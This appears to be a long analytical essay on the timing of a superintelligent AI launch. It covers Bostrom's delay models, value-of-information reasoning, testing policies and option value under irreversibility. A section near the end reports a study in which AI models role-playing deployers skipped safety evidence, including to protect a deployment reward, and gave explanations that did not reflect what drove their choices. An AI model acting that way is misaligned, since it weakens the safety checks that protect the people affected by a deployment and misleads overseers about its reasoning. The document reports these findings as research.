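The two measures conflict. Waiting 38 years would leave people now alive worse off than launching immediately with a 50% chance of extinction, since most of them would die before the launch. But life expectancy changes little near its peak, so waits of 5 and 15 years are almost equally good for existing people, while the longer wait raises humanity's chance of survival by 18 percentage points. Anyone who gives even slight weight to future generations should therefore prefer 15 years to 5.

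The constant death rate in the model also makes short delays look worse than they are. At the model's rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent. People have about 40 years left on average, but their deaths are concentrated towards the end of that period. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the threshold would be about 6 percent and the wait about 20 years. Today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise, so the best launch date for its members is between 9 and 20 years away.

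### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

How long it is worth waiting depends heavily on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. The figures below use the same starting catastrophe probability (50 percent), death rates and background risk as before.

| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold for existing people | Their best wait | Threshold for humanity's survival | Best wait for humanity |
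|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 9% | 170 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 1.9% | 64 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 0.14% | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 0.04% | 3.1 years |

Existing people should wait longest when safety work lowers the risk at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50 percent, their best wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year, they should not wait at all. At 1 percent a year, for example, the first year of work lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. That adds about 7 years to life expectancy, plus the year lived while waiting, but the delay takes away 17.5 years. At 90 percent a year, the risk falls to 5 percent after one year and 0.5 percent after two, so there is soon too little risk left to justify waiting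 longer.

If the goal is humanity's survival, launching immediately is also best, but only when safety progress is below 0.1 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, the best launch date by this measure is 170 years away, while by the other measure it is today.

If safety research barely works and the only options are this system or none, a developer should launch sooner for the sake of existing people, because they would die before the system became much safer. This argument is much weaker if slow progress is a sign that the design is wrong and another design could be safer.

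A higher starting risk lengthens the wait. At 10 percent progress a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is about 8 months from a starting risk of 20 percent and 15.9 years from 99 percent. At 1 percent a year, the best wait from 99 percent is 35.5 years. His table gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent at that rate, but his formula gives about 31. It is best never to launch only at a starting risk of 99 percent with no progress, because that risk is above the 97 percent break-even level.

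All of this assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, so each year of waiting removes fewer percentage points than the year before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also assumes diminishing returns, and that failure is almost certain if a developer does no safety research before launching. No one has fitted these assumptions to data on how research has made AI systems safer.

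### Which other dangers does delay add?

McAleese instead assumes that the risk falls in a straight line. He estimates that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would carry a risk of about 50 percent, and he guesses that alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point a year. At that rate, the problem would be solved in about 50 years. He expects researchers to solve the easiest problems first, which would slow progress. But he also expects more researchers to join the field, and their work to become more relevant as AI designs get closer to the final one. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel.

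If the risk falls in a straight line, each year of work adds the same amount of safety. For humanity's survival, a gain of one percentage point a year exceeds the background risk of 0.1 percent throughout the 50 years, so the best plan is to finish the work before launching. For people now alive, the one-point gain adds 14 years of life expectancy, or 15 counting the year spent waiting, but they lose 17.5 years by waiting. They should therefore want the launch at once, even though the research would eventually remove all the risk.

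McAleese puts the total state risk from other sources at about 0.003 percent a year. He uses Toby Ord's estimates of 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and adds smaller figures for natural pandemics and other natural disasters. A year of alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk as these dangers add. In the earlier example with 10 percent progress a year, lowering the background risk from 0.1 to 0.003 percent would lengthen humanity's best wait from 38 to about 71 years.

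New technologies are a greater danger. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, the 8 percent is a little under 0.1 percent a year, about the same as the background risk in the example.

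But these dangers may arrive unevenly, each with a particular invention. Launching superintelligence first could let humanity avoid dangers that it would otherwise face in addition to the AI risk. Suppose a technology with a 1 in 30 chance of causing extinction is about to arrive, and a well-behaved superintelligence could make it harmless. With the other figures unchanged, the launch threshold just before its arrival would rise from about 1 percent to about 6 percent. If the AI risk were higher than that, humanity would still do better to face the new technology and continue the safety work.

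McAleese doubts that rushing to build superintelligence before other dangerous technologies arrive would lower total risk, because rushing leaves less time for alignment research. He would rather slow those technologies too, which would avoid the trade-off but require a lot of international cooperation. Delay might also increase the risk from AI itself. If computer hardware keeps getting cheaper, more groups will be able to build a dangerous system, including some that can't afford a safety team. He still thinks waiting an extra year might lower total risk, but he doesn't say the same of waiting centuries, because alignment research will probably reach diminishing returns while the danger from other technologies continues.

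### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Discounting the future usually makes existing people want to wait longer. At a discount rate ρ, the threshold in Bostrom's model becomes (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + k). In the worked example, a 3 percent rate lowers the threshold from 18.6 to 15.1 percent and lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The wait lengthens because discounting shrinks the value of the centuries of extra life that make up most of the benefit of success, while the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy, keep most of their value.

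When progress on safety is slow, discounting can change the answer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, existing people should launch at once if they don't discount the future, but wait 29 years if they discount it at a 3 percent rate. At that discount rate, they should never launch if there is no progress, because the 50 percent risk is above the break-even risk of about 44 percent.

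A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, because each year of delay postpones the improvement. Bostrom's formulas give the following waits for a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Discount rate | Same quality of life after launch | Quality of life doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
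| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait if the launch only makes life longer, because the gain comes in the far future and impatient people care less about it. If the launch also makes life better from the first day, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want that improvement soon.

The threshold can't rise above (m0 + ρ) / (m0 + ρ + k), however good life after the launch might be. With a 3 percent discount rate, this limit is 34 percent. Even a paradise would be worth waiting 3.6 years for, because people who want to reach it should also want a better chance of reaching it.

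With doubled quality of life and a 3 percent discount rate, accounting for risk aversion as Bostrom measures it lengthens the wait further, from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone from 24.7 to 20.6 percent. In the same table, that chance falls to about 4 percent only when safety work removes half the risk each year.

Some of the waits recommended under risk aversion have little to do with safety. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 1.9 years, which lowers the risk only to 49.9 percent. The model counts only years lived from now on and gives the first of them the most weight, so people gain by living a little longer before taking almost the same gamble. Including the years they had already lived would largely remove this reason to wait.

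### A burst of progress once the system exists

Safety work may not progress steadily. Before a powerful system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it in a restricted setting, raise its capabilities slowly while they look for failures, and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects this to produce a burst of progress, followed by slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems.

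His multiphase model divides the time after the system becomes available into four stages. Risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years (about three and a half months), then 25 percent a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, depending on the scenario, and by 2 percent a year after that. A risk of 50 percent would fall to about 35 percent by the end of the first stage and 26 percent after 1.3 years. Five more years at 5 percent would lower it only to 20 percent.

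Bostrom calculates the best length of pause for eight scenarios and seven starting risks, taking into account discounting, risk aversion and a better life after launch. If the system is available now and later progress is 5 percent a year, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. For a starting risk of 1 percent, it is best not to pause.

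The pauses depend directly on the assumed stages. In the eight scenarios, 44 of the 56 results include a pause, and 32 of those pauses end exactly when one stage gives way to the next, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. This happens because slower progress raises the launch threshold. Without risk aversion, the threshold is about 12 percent while risk is falling by 25 percent a year, and jumps to about 37 percent when progress slows to 5 percent a year. A system with a 26 percent probability of catastrophe therefore becomes worth launching when progress slows, even though it is no safer. If progress slowed to 10 percent a year instead of 5, the best pause from a starting risk of 50 percent would be 4.1 years instead of 1.3.

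The risk can also be very high at the end of a short pause. If the risk starts at 99 percent and later progress is 5 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch after 6.3 years of work, even though the chance of catastrophe is still 40 percent. This is because Bostrom assumes that launching would bring large benefits to existing people and that further work would achieve little.

He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning build the system quickly, then pause before launching it. If the decision-maker can also shorten development, doing so is the better choice in many of his scenarios. In one, development would normally take 20 years, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. The best plan is to complete the system immediately and launch it after 1.3 years. That is almost 20 years earlier than without the acceleration, but the risk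 at launch is about 26 percent instead of 10 percent.

The case for acceleration is weaker than the case for a pause. A pause is useful if having the real system makes safety work more productive. Acceleration also requires the resulting burst of safety progress to be just as large when researchers have had much less time to prepare. If they need those years to develop tools and train people, rushing would lose some of the later progress too. Acceleration is also meant to benefit people now alive, and an impersonal view would reject it.

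The best length for the pause also depends on death rates. Bostrom thinks systems just short of full capability are more likely to raise them quickly than to lower them, since new weapons could spread before new medicines pass clinical trials. If the system is available now and later progress is 5 percent a year, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause for a starting risk of 20 percent from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If deaths instead fell to the rate expected after a successful launch, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Effective treatments for ageing developed without the system would therefore be a strong reason to wait longer.

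The multiphase model fixes the pause in advance, whatever tests might show in the meantime.

### Would the launch keep being postponed?

One objection to these models is that following them could delay a launch forever. The people alive next year will also have about 40 years left on average. If the best wait under the model is 9.4 years today, it might seem that it will still be 9.4 years next year, and every year after that.

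In the basic model this doesn't happen, because the risk falls during the wait. After one year it is 45 percent instead of 50, and the formula gives a remaining wait of 8.4 years. After five years it is 29.5 percent, and the remaining wait is 4.4 years. The threshold stays at 18.6 percent, so the launch date doesn't change.

The planned launch date keeps moving back if the expected progress never comes. A developer who always forecasts that risk will fall by 10 percent a year, but never reduces it, will calculate a further wait of 9.4 years every time. The same happens if the developer keeps replacing the system with a more capable one whose risk is back at 50 percent. Comparing past forecasts with results would expose the forecasting mistake. If the true rate of progress turns out to be below 2.3 percent a year, a developer acting for existing people should stop waiting, but one acting for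 humanity's survival may need to wait much longer.

Changes in the population can also delay the launch. With realistic death rates, the people alive today become more eager to launch as they age. But over that time many of them will die, and younger people, who can wait longer, will be born. The delay is still limited if safety keeps improving. If the population's death rate stayed at 0.8 percent, the risk threshold for launching would stay at about 6 percent, and the risk would fall to that level after about 20 years.

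Bostrom considers a more troublesome case, in which the people who influence the launch are never very old or very sick. They might sensibly choose a date decades away, but then a new group could replace them and choose another. In the extreme case, the decision-makers' death rate is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. If the launch would not improve their quality of life, the threshold is zero, and they should wait as long as safety is improving at all. If it would double their quality of life and they discount the future at 3 percent a year, the threshold is about 11 percent, so even people in almost no danger of dying should eventually launch.

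Hyperbolic discounting can also lead to repeated postponement, even when the people and the facts stay the same. It is the tendency to give much more weight to what happens now than to what happens even slightly later. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. An ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50 percent a minute to explain the hesitation.

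Suppose launching feels like a loss of 30 units on the day but only 10 when it is a year or more away, and each year of delay adds a loss of 5. In advance, people prefer launching on the planned date, a loss of 10, to launching a year later, a loss of 15. When the date arrives, launching feels like a loss of 30 and waiting another year like a loss of 15, so they wait. They face the same choice a year later, and they can go on postponing indefinitely while sincerely intending to launch next year.

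Bostrom thinks that if several developers could launch, competition would probably prevent endless delay. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the launch date, because a temporary pause could then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

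## What is a better risk estimate worth?

A developer who tests the system during the pause can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. The value of information measures the gain from being able to do so. To calculate it, the developer first finds the value of the best option given present knowledge. The developer then finds the value of the best option after each possible test result and averages these values, weighting each by the probability of its result. The value of the information is this average minus the value of the best option given present knowledge.

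Perfect information removes the uncertainty. *Value of Information* (van Dorp and Mazzuchi, 2006) describes it as advice from a clairvoyant, an expert who is never wrong. If an owner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a system is dangerous, the owner should also expect a 30 percent chance that the clairvoyant will call it dangerous. The owner can therefore work out what the advice is worth before asking for it, and no real test of the same question can be worth more than that.

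*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains two ways to measure the value of information when people are averse to risk. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer used the increase in expected utility, while Ronald Howard used the most a person should pay for the information. Testing an AI system mostly takes time rather than money, so Ronald Howard's measure becomes the longest delay worth accepting to see the result.

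### One decision, several tests

Suppose a successful launch is worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and never launching 0.3. The break-even risk is then 70 percent. The owner thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the system is safe, meaning that launching it has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous, meaning that launching it has a 90 percent chance of catastrophe. Launching a safe system is worth 0.95 and launching a dangerous one 0.10, so launching without a test is worth 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695. Never launching is worth only 0.3, so without further evidence the owner should launch.

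An owner who knew which kind of system it was would launch only a safe one. The decision would then be worth 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.755, so perfect information about the system adds 0.06. (Foreseeing the outcome of the launch itself would add 0.0915, because even a safe system has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe.)

A real test makes mistakes. One that catches 80 percent of dangerous systems but also fails 10 percent of safe ones adds only about 0.0025. A test that catches 95 percent of dangerous systems and fails 5 percent of safe ones adds about 0.034, more than 13 times as much. The last column of the table assumes that each year of delay loses 2.5 percent of the value of launching untested, in line with Bostrom's yearly death rate of 1 in 40, and that waiting does not make the system safer.

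| Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems failed | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail | Value added | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 3.5 years |
| 95% | 5% | 6.9% | 80.7% | 0.034 | 2 years |
| 80% | 10% | 12.4% | 70.8% | 0.0025 | 7 weeks |
| 80% | 15% | 12.8% | 64.1% | 0 | None |

The test in the last row is informative, since a failure would raise the owner's estimate of the catastrophe probability from 30.5 percent to 64.1 percent. But 64.1 percent is still below the break-even risk, so the owner would launch either way, and the test is worth nothing to this decision. It might still be useful for another decision, such as how closely to monitor the system after launch.

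False alarms do so much damage here because they are expensive. Stopping a dangerous system gains 0.2, the difference between 0.3 and 0.1. Stopping a safe one loses 0.65. As long as the owner would act on a failed test, the test therefore adds

0.06 × (share of dangerous systems caught) − 0.455 × (share of safe systems failed)

Halving the false alarms of the test that catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones would raise its value to about 0.025. Catching 95 percent of dangerous systems instead, while still wrongly failing 10 percent of safe ones, would raise it only to about 0.012.

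The test's value also depends on the owner's initial estimate of the risk. If the owner put the chance that the system is dangerous at 28 percent instead of 30, the same 80 percent test would be worthless, because a failure would no longer raise the estimate above 70 percent. A regulator who started at 40 percent would value the test at 0.025, ten times as much as the owner does at 30 percent. A confident developer can therefore decline a test that an outsider thinks is well worth the delay, even when both have calculated correctly.

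Much of a test's value depends on whether the owner has something useful to do if the system fails. So far, the owner has had no better option after a failed test than giving up. Suppose the owner could instead rebuild the system, and that rebuilding is worth 0.6 after allowing for the delay. Without a test, the owner would still launch, because launching is worth 0.695. After a failed test, the owner would rebuild, and this option would raise the value of the weak test from 0.0025 to about 0.096.

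### Can more evidence make a decision worse?

In the table, no test has a negative value. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of an ideal reasoner's decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which uses a simple fact about maximums.

The test that catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones serves as an example. The figures below are each option's contribution to expected value, already weighted by the probability of the test result.

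| | System passes | System fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.6045 | 0.0905 | 0.695 |
| Never launch | 0.207 | 0.093 | 0.3 |

Without the test, the owner has to choose one row, and the better row totals 0.695. The test lets the owner choose the better figure in each column, which gives 0.6045 + 0.093 = 0.6975. Choosing by column can never give a lower total, because the owner can still pick the same row in both columns. The two totals are equal only if one option is best, or tied for best, whatever the test result.

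The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that collecting it doesn't change the facts that decide how each option turns out, and that the same options remain open afterwards. It also assumes that the reasoner updates probabilities by Bayes' rule and expects to choose the best option once the result is in. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz examines what the proof presupposes and says the unrestricted claim, that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one, is clearly false.

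Testing a powerful AI system can break most of these conditions. Testing takes time, and it may be dangerous because it requires running the system. In the example, a 0.4 percent chance that the test caused the catastrophe would cancel the gain from the 80 percent test. People may also respond badly to the result. One test in the first table wrongly fails 15 percent of safe systems. An ideal reasoner would ignore a failure on this test and lose nothing, but an owner bound by a rule never to launch after a failed test would end up 0.02 worse off than with no test. Good's theorem does not support such a rule, though it might still be sensible for an owner who could not be trusted to judge when a failure mattered.

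Good assumed that people learn the evidence for certain, but an evaluator may be unsure what a test showed, such as whether a model's odd reply was an attempt at deception or a mistake. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to people who update on uncertain evidence of this kind.

Good was answering a question about probability in general, which the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both were correct given the evidence they used. Torsell traces versions of Good's answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

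### A policy instead of a date

Bostrom adds tests to his multiphase model, and in his version a failed test leads to more safety work. The developer does not know the system's probability of catastrophe but considers seven values equally likely: 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Safety work lowers the true probability at the same changing rates as before, and a new test follows each 20 percent reduction in the remaining risk. Bostrom ties tests to safety progress rather than elapsed time because he expects researchers to learn how to probe a system as they make it safer.

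The chance that the system fails a test equals its catastrophe probability at the time. The developer then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the seven risk levels, based on how likely the result was at that level. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24 percent, and a fail raises it to about 64 percent.

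These tests are fairly good at identifying a terrible system but poor at telling a moderately dangerous one from a safer one. A system whose risk started at 99 percent has only a 4 percent chance of passing the first three tests, even though its risk falls during testing. A system that started at 50 percent has a 30 percent chance of passing all three, and its risk at the third is still about 26 percent. Substantial doubt remains even after three passes, when the developer estimates the risk at 8.5 percent.

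The tests are also infrequent. If the system is available now and later progress is 5 percent a year, the first three tests come after about 2, 7 and 20 months, and the fourth only after six years. Bostrom treats the results as independent for a given level of risk. If real tests shared a blind spot, passing a second or third would add less reassurance than the model assumes. Real tests also may not be informative enough to support numbers like these.

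Every 0.05 years, the developer either launches or continues working. Bostrom finds the best choice by starting from the last possible date and reasoning backwards, so each decision accounts for the choices that later results would allow. The solution is a policy, a rule for whether to launch given the date and the developer's beliefs. To see what testing contributes, he compares this policy with the best fixed pause for a developer who starts with the same seven possibilities and learns nothing more about which is true.

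| Years until the system exists | Later safety progress a year | Average wait, no tests | Average wait, tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch, tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 0 | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
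| 5 | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

Testing lengthens the average wait in half of the scenarios and shortens it in the other half. In the second row, a developer without tests always waits 6.3 years, because it cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one. With tests, it can launch promising systems much sooner. On average, it launches about two years earlier with 1.5 percentage points more risk, and is still better off by the model's measure. Better evidence therefore does not always lead to a safer launch. Someone who gave more weight to future generations would care less about launching two years earlier and more about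 the added risk.

All eight gains are positive, as Good's theorem requires, because the tests cost nothing beyond the safety work that triggers them. They are also small. Bostrom attributes this mainly to how rare and insensitive he assumes the tests to be, and points out that real tests could also show researchers which problems to work on next. The last row has another explanation. There, 20 years of progress before the system exists bring even the worst of the seven levels down from 99 to about 12 percent, and the first 0.3 years of work on the finished system bring it to about 8 percent. By then hardly any result could justify a long delay, so the tests have very little to change. (Bostrom's text says that the seven levels describe the risk when the system becomes available. His figures for the six scenarios with a development period fit only if the levels describe the risk at the start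 of that period.)

In the model, not knowing the risk also delays launch. If the system is available now and later progress is 5 percent a year, a developer who knows that the risk is 1 percent launches immediately, while one who has to find out from tests waits 1.4 years on average. For a system whose risk starts at 50 percent, the average wait with testing is 4.9 years, compared with 1.3 years if the developer knows the risk.

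### Do higher stakes justify longer study?

Whether a decision about the survival of humanity deserves far more study than a decision about money depends on how the harm from delay relates to the stakes.

Suppose someone must choose between two courses of action. The right one gains M and the wrong one loses M. At first the chance of choosing correctly is 50 percent. Study raises it towards a limit of 95 percent, closing half of the remaining gap every ten years. If study has a fixed yearly cost, higher stakes justify more of it. If M is $20 million and a research team costs $1 million a year, the best length of study is about three years. Doubling M raises it to about 13 years.

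Now suppose that delay costs a share of whatever is at stake, because the value of the decision shrinks at a rate r while the study continues. If P(t) is the chance of choosing correctly after t years, the expected value is

M × (2P(t) − 1) × e^(−rt)

M multiplies the whole expression, so it has no effect on which t is best. The best time to stop is

t = (1/k) × ln(1 + k/r)

where k is the speed of learning, about 0.069 a year if half of the gap closes every ten years. If delay costs 30 percent a year, the best length of study is three years, whether the stake is a dollar or the future of civilisation. If delay costs 2.5 percent a year, it is 19 years. A higher stake makes a mistake worse, but it makes each year of delay more expensive in the same proportion.

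How long to study also depends on the chance of being right at the start. Someone who starts with a 75 percent chance and loses 30 percent a year to delay should act at once. If the loss is 2.5 percent a year, that starting chance shortens the best length of study from 19 years to about seven and a half.

The same cancellation occurs in the minimalist model of humanity's survival, where the launch threshold is r / (r + k). The threshold does not depend on the number of future people, because a failed launch and a natural catastrophe would each destroy the same future. Counting future generations lengthens the best wait only because each year of delay is then a smaller loss relative to what is at stake.

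The stakes matter again if they raise one side of the comparison more than the other. In the worked example, suppose a catastrophe is worth −1 instead of 0, while success and never launching keep their values. Launching untested is now worth 0.39, still more than the 0.3 for never launching, but the weak test now adds 0.222 instead of 0.0025. A launch that could destroy far more than it could create therefore justifies much more testing than one whose gains and losses grow together. Salaries, computing costs and a company's lost revenue do not grow with the number of lives at risk, so they become less important as the stakes rise.

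The formula also assumes that the share lost to delay stays constant. If that share is small now but likely to be much larger later, perhaps because the economy is about to grow very quickly, the best time to study is before it rises. Higher stakes might also attract more researchers and speed up learning. In the case with a 50 percent starting chance, the best length of study would fall from 19 years to about 14 if half of the gap closed every five years instead of every ten.

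### Do AI models ask for the evidence?

A developer might leave some deployment decisions to AI systems, which would then have to decide whether a safety check was worth doing. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this choice in four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model played a professional about to deploy a system in healthcare, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. The model could inspect the safety evidence or skip it and deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

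The 900 versions of the task varied the chance that an inspection would reveal a problem (10, 40 or 70 percent), how serious past problems had been, the cost of inspection and how the prompt presented the evidence. Each model attempted every version five times. When the prompt offered a named safety report, Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3 percent of attempts, Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68.4 percent and o3 in 48.3 percent. The prompts told the models that evidence might be available, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice on their own that evidence was missing.

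The severity of past problems had the largest effect on how often the models inspected. o3 inspected in 15 percent of attempts when past problems had been trivial and in 89 percent when they had been serious. This is roughly consistent with the value of information, because the trivial problems were mislabelled settings that needed no repair before launch, so finding one should not change the decision to deploy. Opus 4.8 still inspected in 85 percent of the trivial cases, which was justified only if it doubted that the next problem would be like the past ones. The effect may not be due to severity alone, because the most serious problem was also of a different kind, a bias against a protected group that could lead to legal action.

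The stated probability had less effect. Raising it from 10 to 70 percent increased inspection by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.8 stayed close to 100 percent. Tafveez finds this effect surprisingly weak, since nearly all of the models' explanations appealed to expected value. How far the models fell short depends on what an ideal reasoner would have done. If an undiscovered serious problem always caused a failure, inspection would be worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, or 15 points at 10 percent and 105 points at 70 percent. The ordinary inspection costs were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, so an ideal reasoner would inspect at the two lowest costs when the probability was 10 percent and at all four when it was 70 percent. If only the two more serious of the four severity levels justified stopping a launch, the overall inspection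 rate would rise by about 25 percentage points, which is more than the models' increases but not dramatically more.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to what changed their decisions. In a follow-up, Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence and changed one detail at a time. When the probability of a problem rose to 70 percent, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the change in more than 90 percent of its explanations but switched to inspecting in only 30 percent of cases. Presenting vague background records as a possible safety report changed 48 to 80 percent of selected decisions across the four models, but their explanations often didn't mention the report.

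In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when the evidence was free and created no further duties. When inspecting meant losing 60 points, the rate fell to 72 percent for Opus 4.8, 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 32 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 18 percent for o3. Tafveez also tested whether the models avoided evidence that would oblige them to act, as people sometimes do. When the evidence was free but o3 had a duty to fix any problem and was warned of possible delay or cancellation, its rate fell from 100 to 40 percent. With the duty but not the cancellation warning, the rate was 86 percent. o3 seems to have been protecting the deployment reward more than avoiding the duty.

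Models that did inspect usually acted on what they found. When they found a problem serious enough to require a halt, both Claude models halted every time, GPT-5.5 halted in 93.8 percent of cases, and o3 in 88 percent.

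## What difference does it make that a launch cannot be undone?

If a launch cannot be undone, finding out afterwards that the system is dangerous comes too late to change the decision. Economists worked out the implications of this in the 1970s, while studying decisions about land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if its size were known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated their model, in which a planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Before the second period, the planner learns what each use is worth. Because development is permanent, the planner can still choose between the two uses only if the land was preserved in the first period.

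*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a planned highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used averages this way.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a 1994 book. A company that can build a factory now or next year holds something like a call option on a share, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy it at a set price. Building the factory uses up that right. Option value is the extra value waiting has because it keeps a choice open until more is known, and a comparison of today's expected values leaves it out.

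### Launching now or in a year

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Launching it is worth 100 if it is safe and −80 if it is dangerous, and never launching is worth zero. Waiting a year reduces the gain from a safe launch by 5 percent and reveals whether the system is safe.

| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −80 | 10 |
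| Wait, learn the truth, launch only if safe | 95 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, launch anyway | 95 | −80 | 7.5 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Launching now is better than never launching, but waiting is worth almost five times as much. Waiting loses an average of 2.5 (half of 5) through delay, but gains an average of 40 (half of 80) because the owner avoids a dangerous launch. If the owner learned nothing during the year, they would lose the 2.5 and gain nothing. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the same comparison to companies, concluding that a company should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

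Economists measure option value in two ways. Arrow, Fisher and Henry subtract the value of waiting without learning from the value of waiting with learning, which gives 47.5 − 7.5 = 40. Dixit and Pindyck subtract the value of the best plan when the owner must decide today from the value of the best plan when waiting is possible, which gives 47.5 − 10 = 37.5. Fisher's argument that the two measures are always equal holds only if an owner who expected to learn nothing would also wait. Here that owner would launch today, so the measures differ by 2.5, the value lost by waiting.

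The chance to learn more before launching greatly lowers the acceptable risk. With 100 to gain and 80 to lose, launching breaks even at a risk of 100/180, or about 56 percent. When waiting is an option, launching is better only if the risk is below 5/85, or about 6 percent, because the gain given up by waiting is then larger on average than the loss it prevents.

Wider uncertainty also favours waiting. If a safe launch were worth 200 and a dangerous one −180, launching now would still be worth 10, but waiting would be worth 95. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves a similar result for companies deciding when to adopt AI. A very large gain from a safe launch favours launching now, because the value lost to delay grows with the gain. With the loss from a dangerous launch held at 80, launching now becomes better once a safe launch is worth more than 1,600.

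Suppose the owner could withdraw a dangerous system after launch. Launching first would then be better than waiting if the harm done before the withdrawal and the loss from withdrawing the system came to less than 5 in total. At a total loss of 4, for example, launching now would be worth (100 − 4)/2, or 48. The limit is this low because the system has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If the chance were 10 percent, the limit would be 45.

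The reasoning is most reliable for an all-or-nothing choice like this one. When the choice is how much to commit, uncertainty and irreversibility do not always favour committing less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that they favour it more often than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Knowledge that comes with time

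In the example, one year of waiting reveals everything. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a case where people learn gradually. Its model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, and if it is, a disaster strikes at an unpredictable time. Some sectors that have already switched then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

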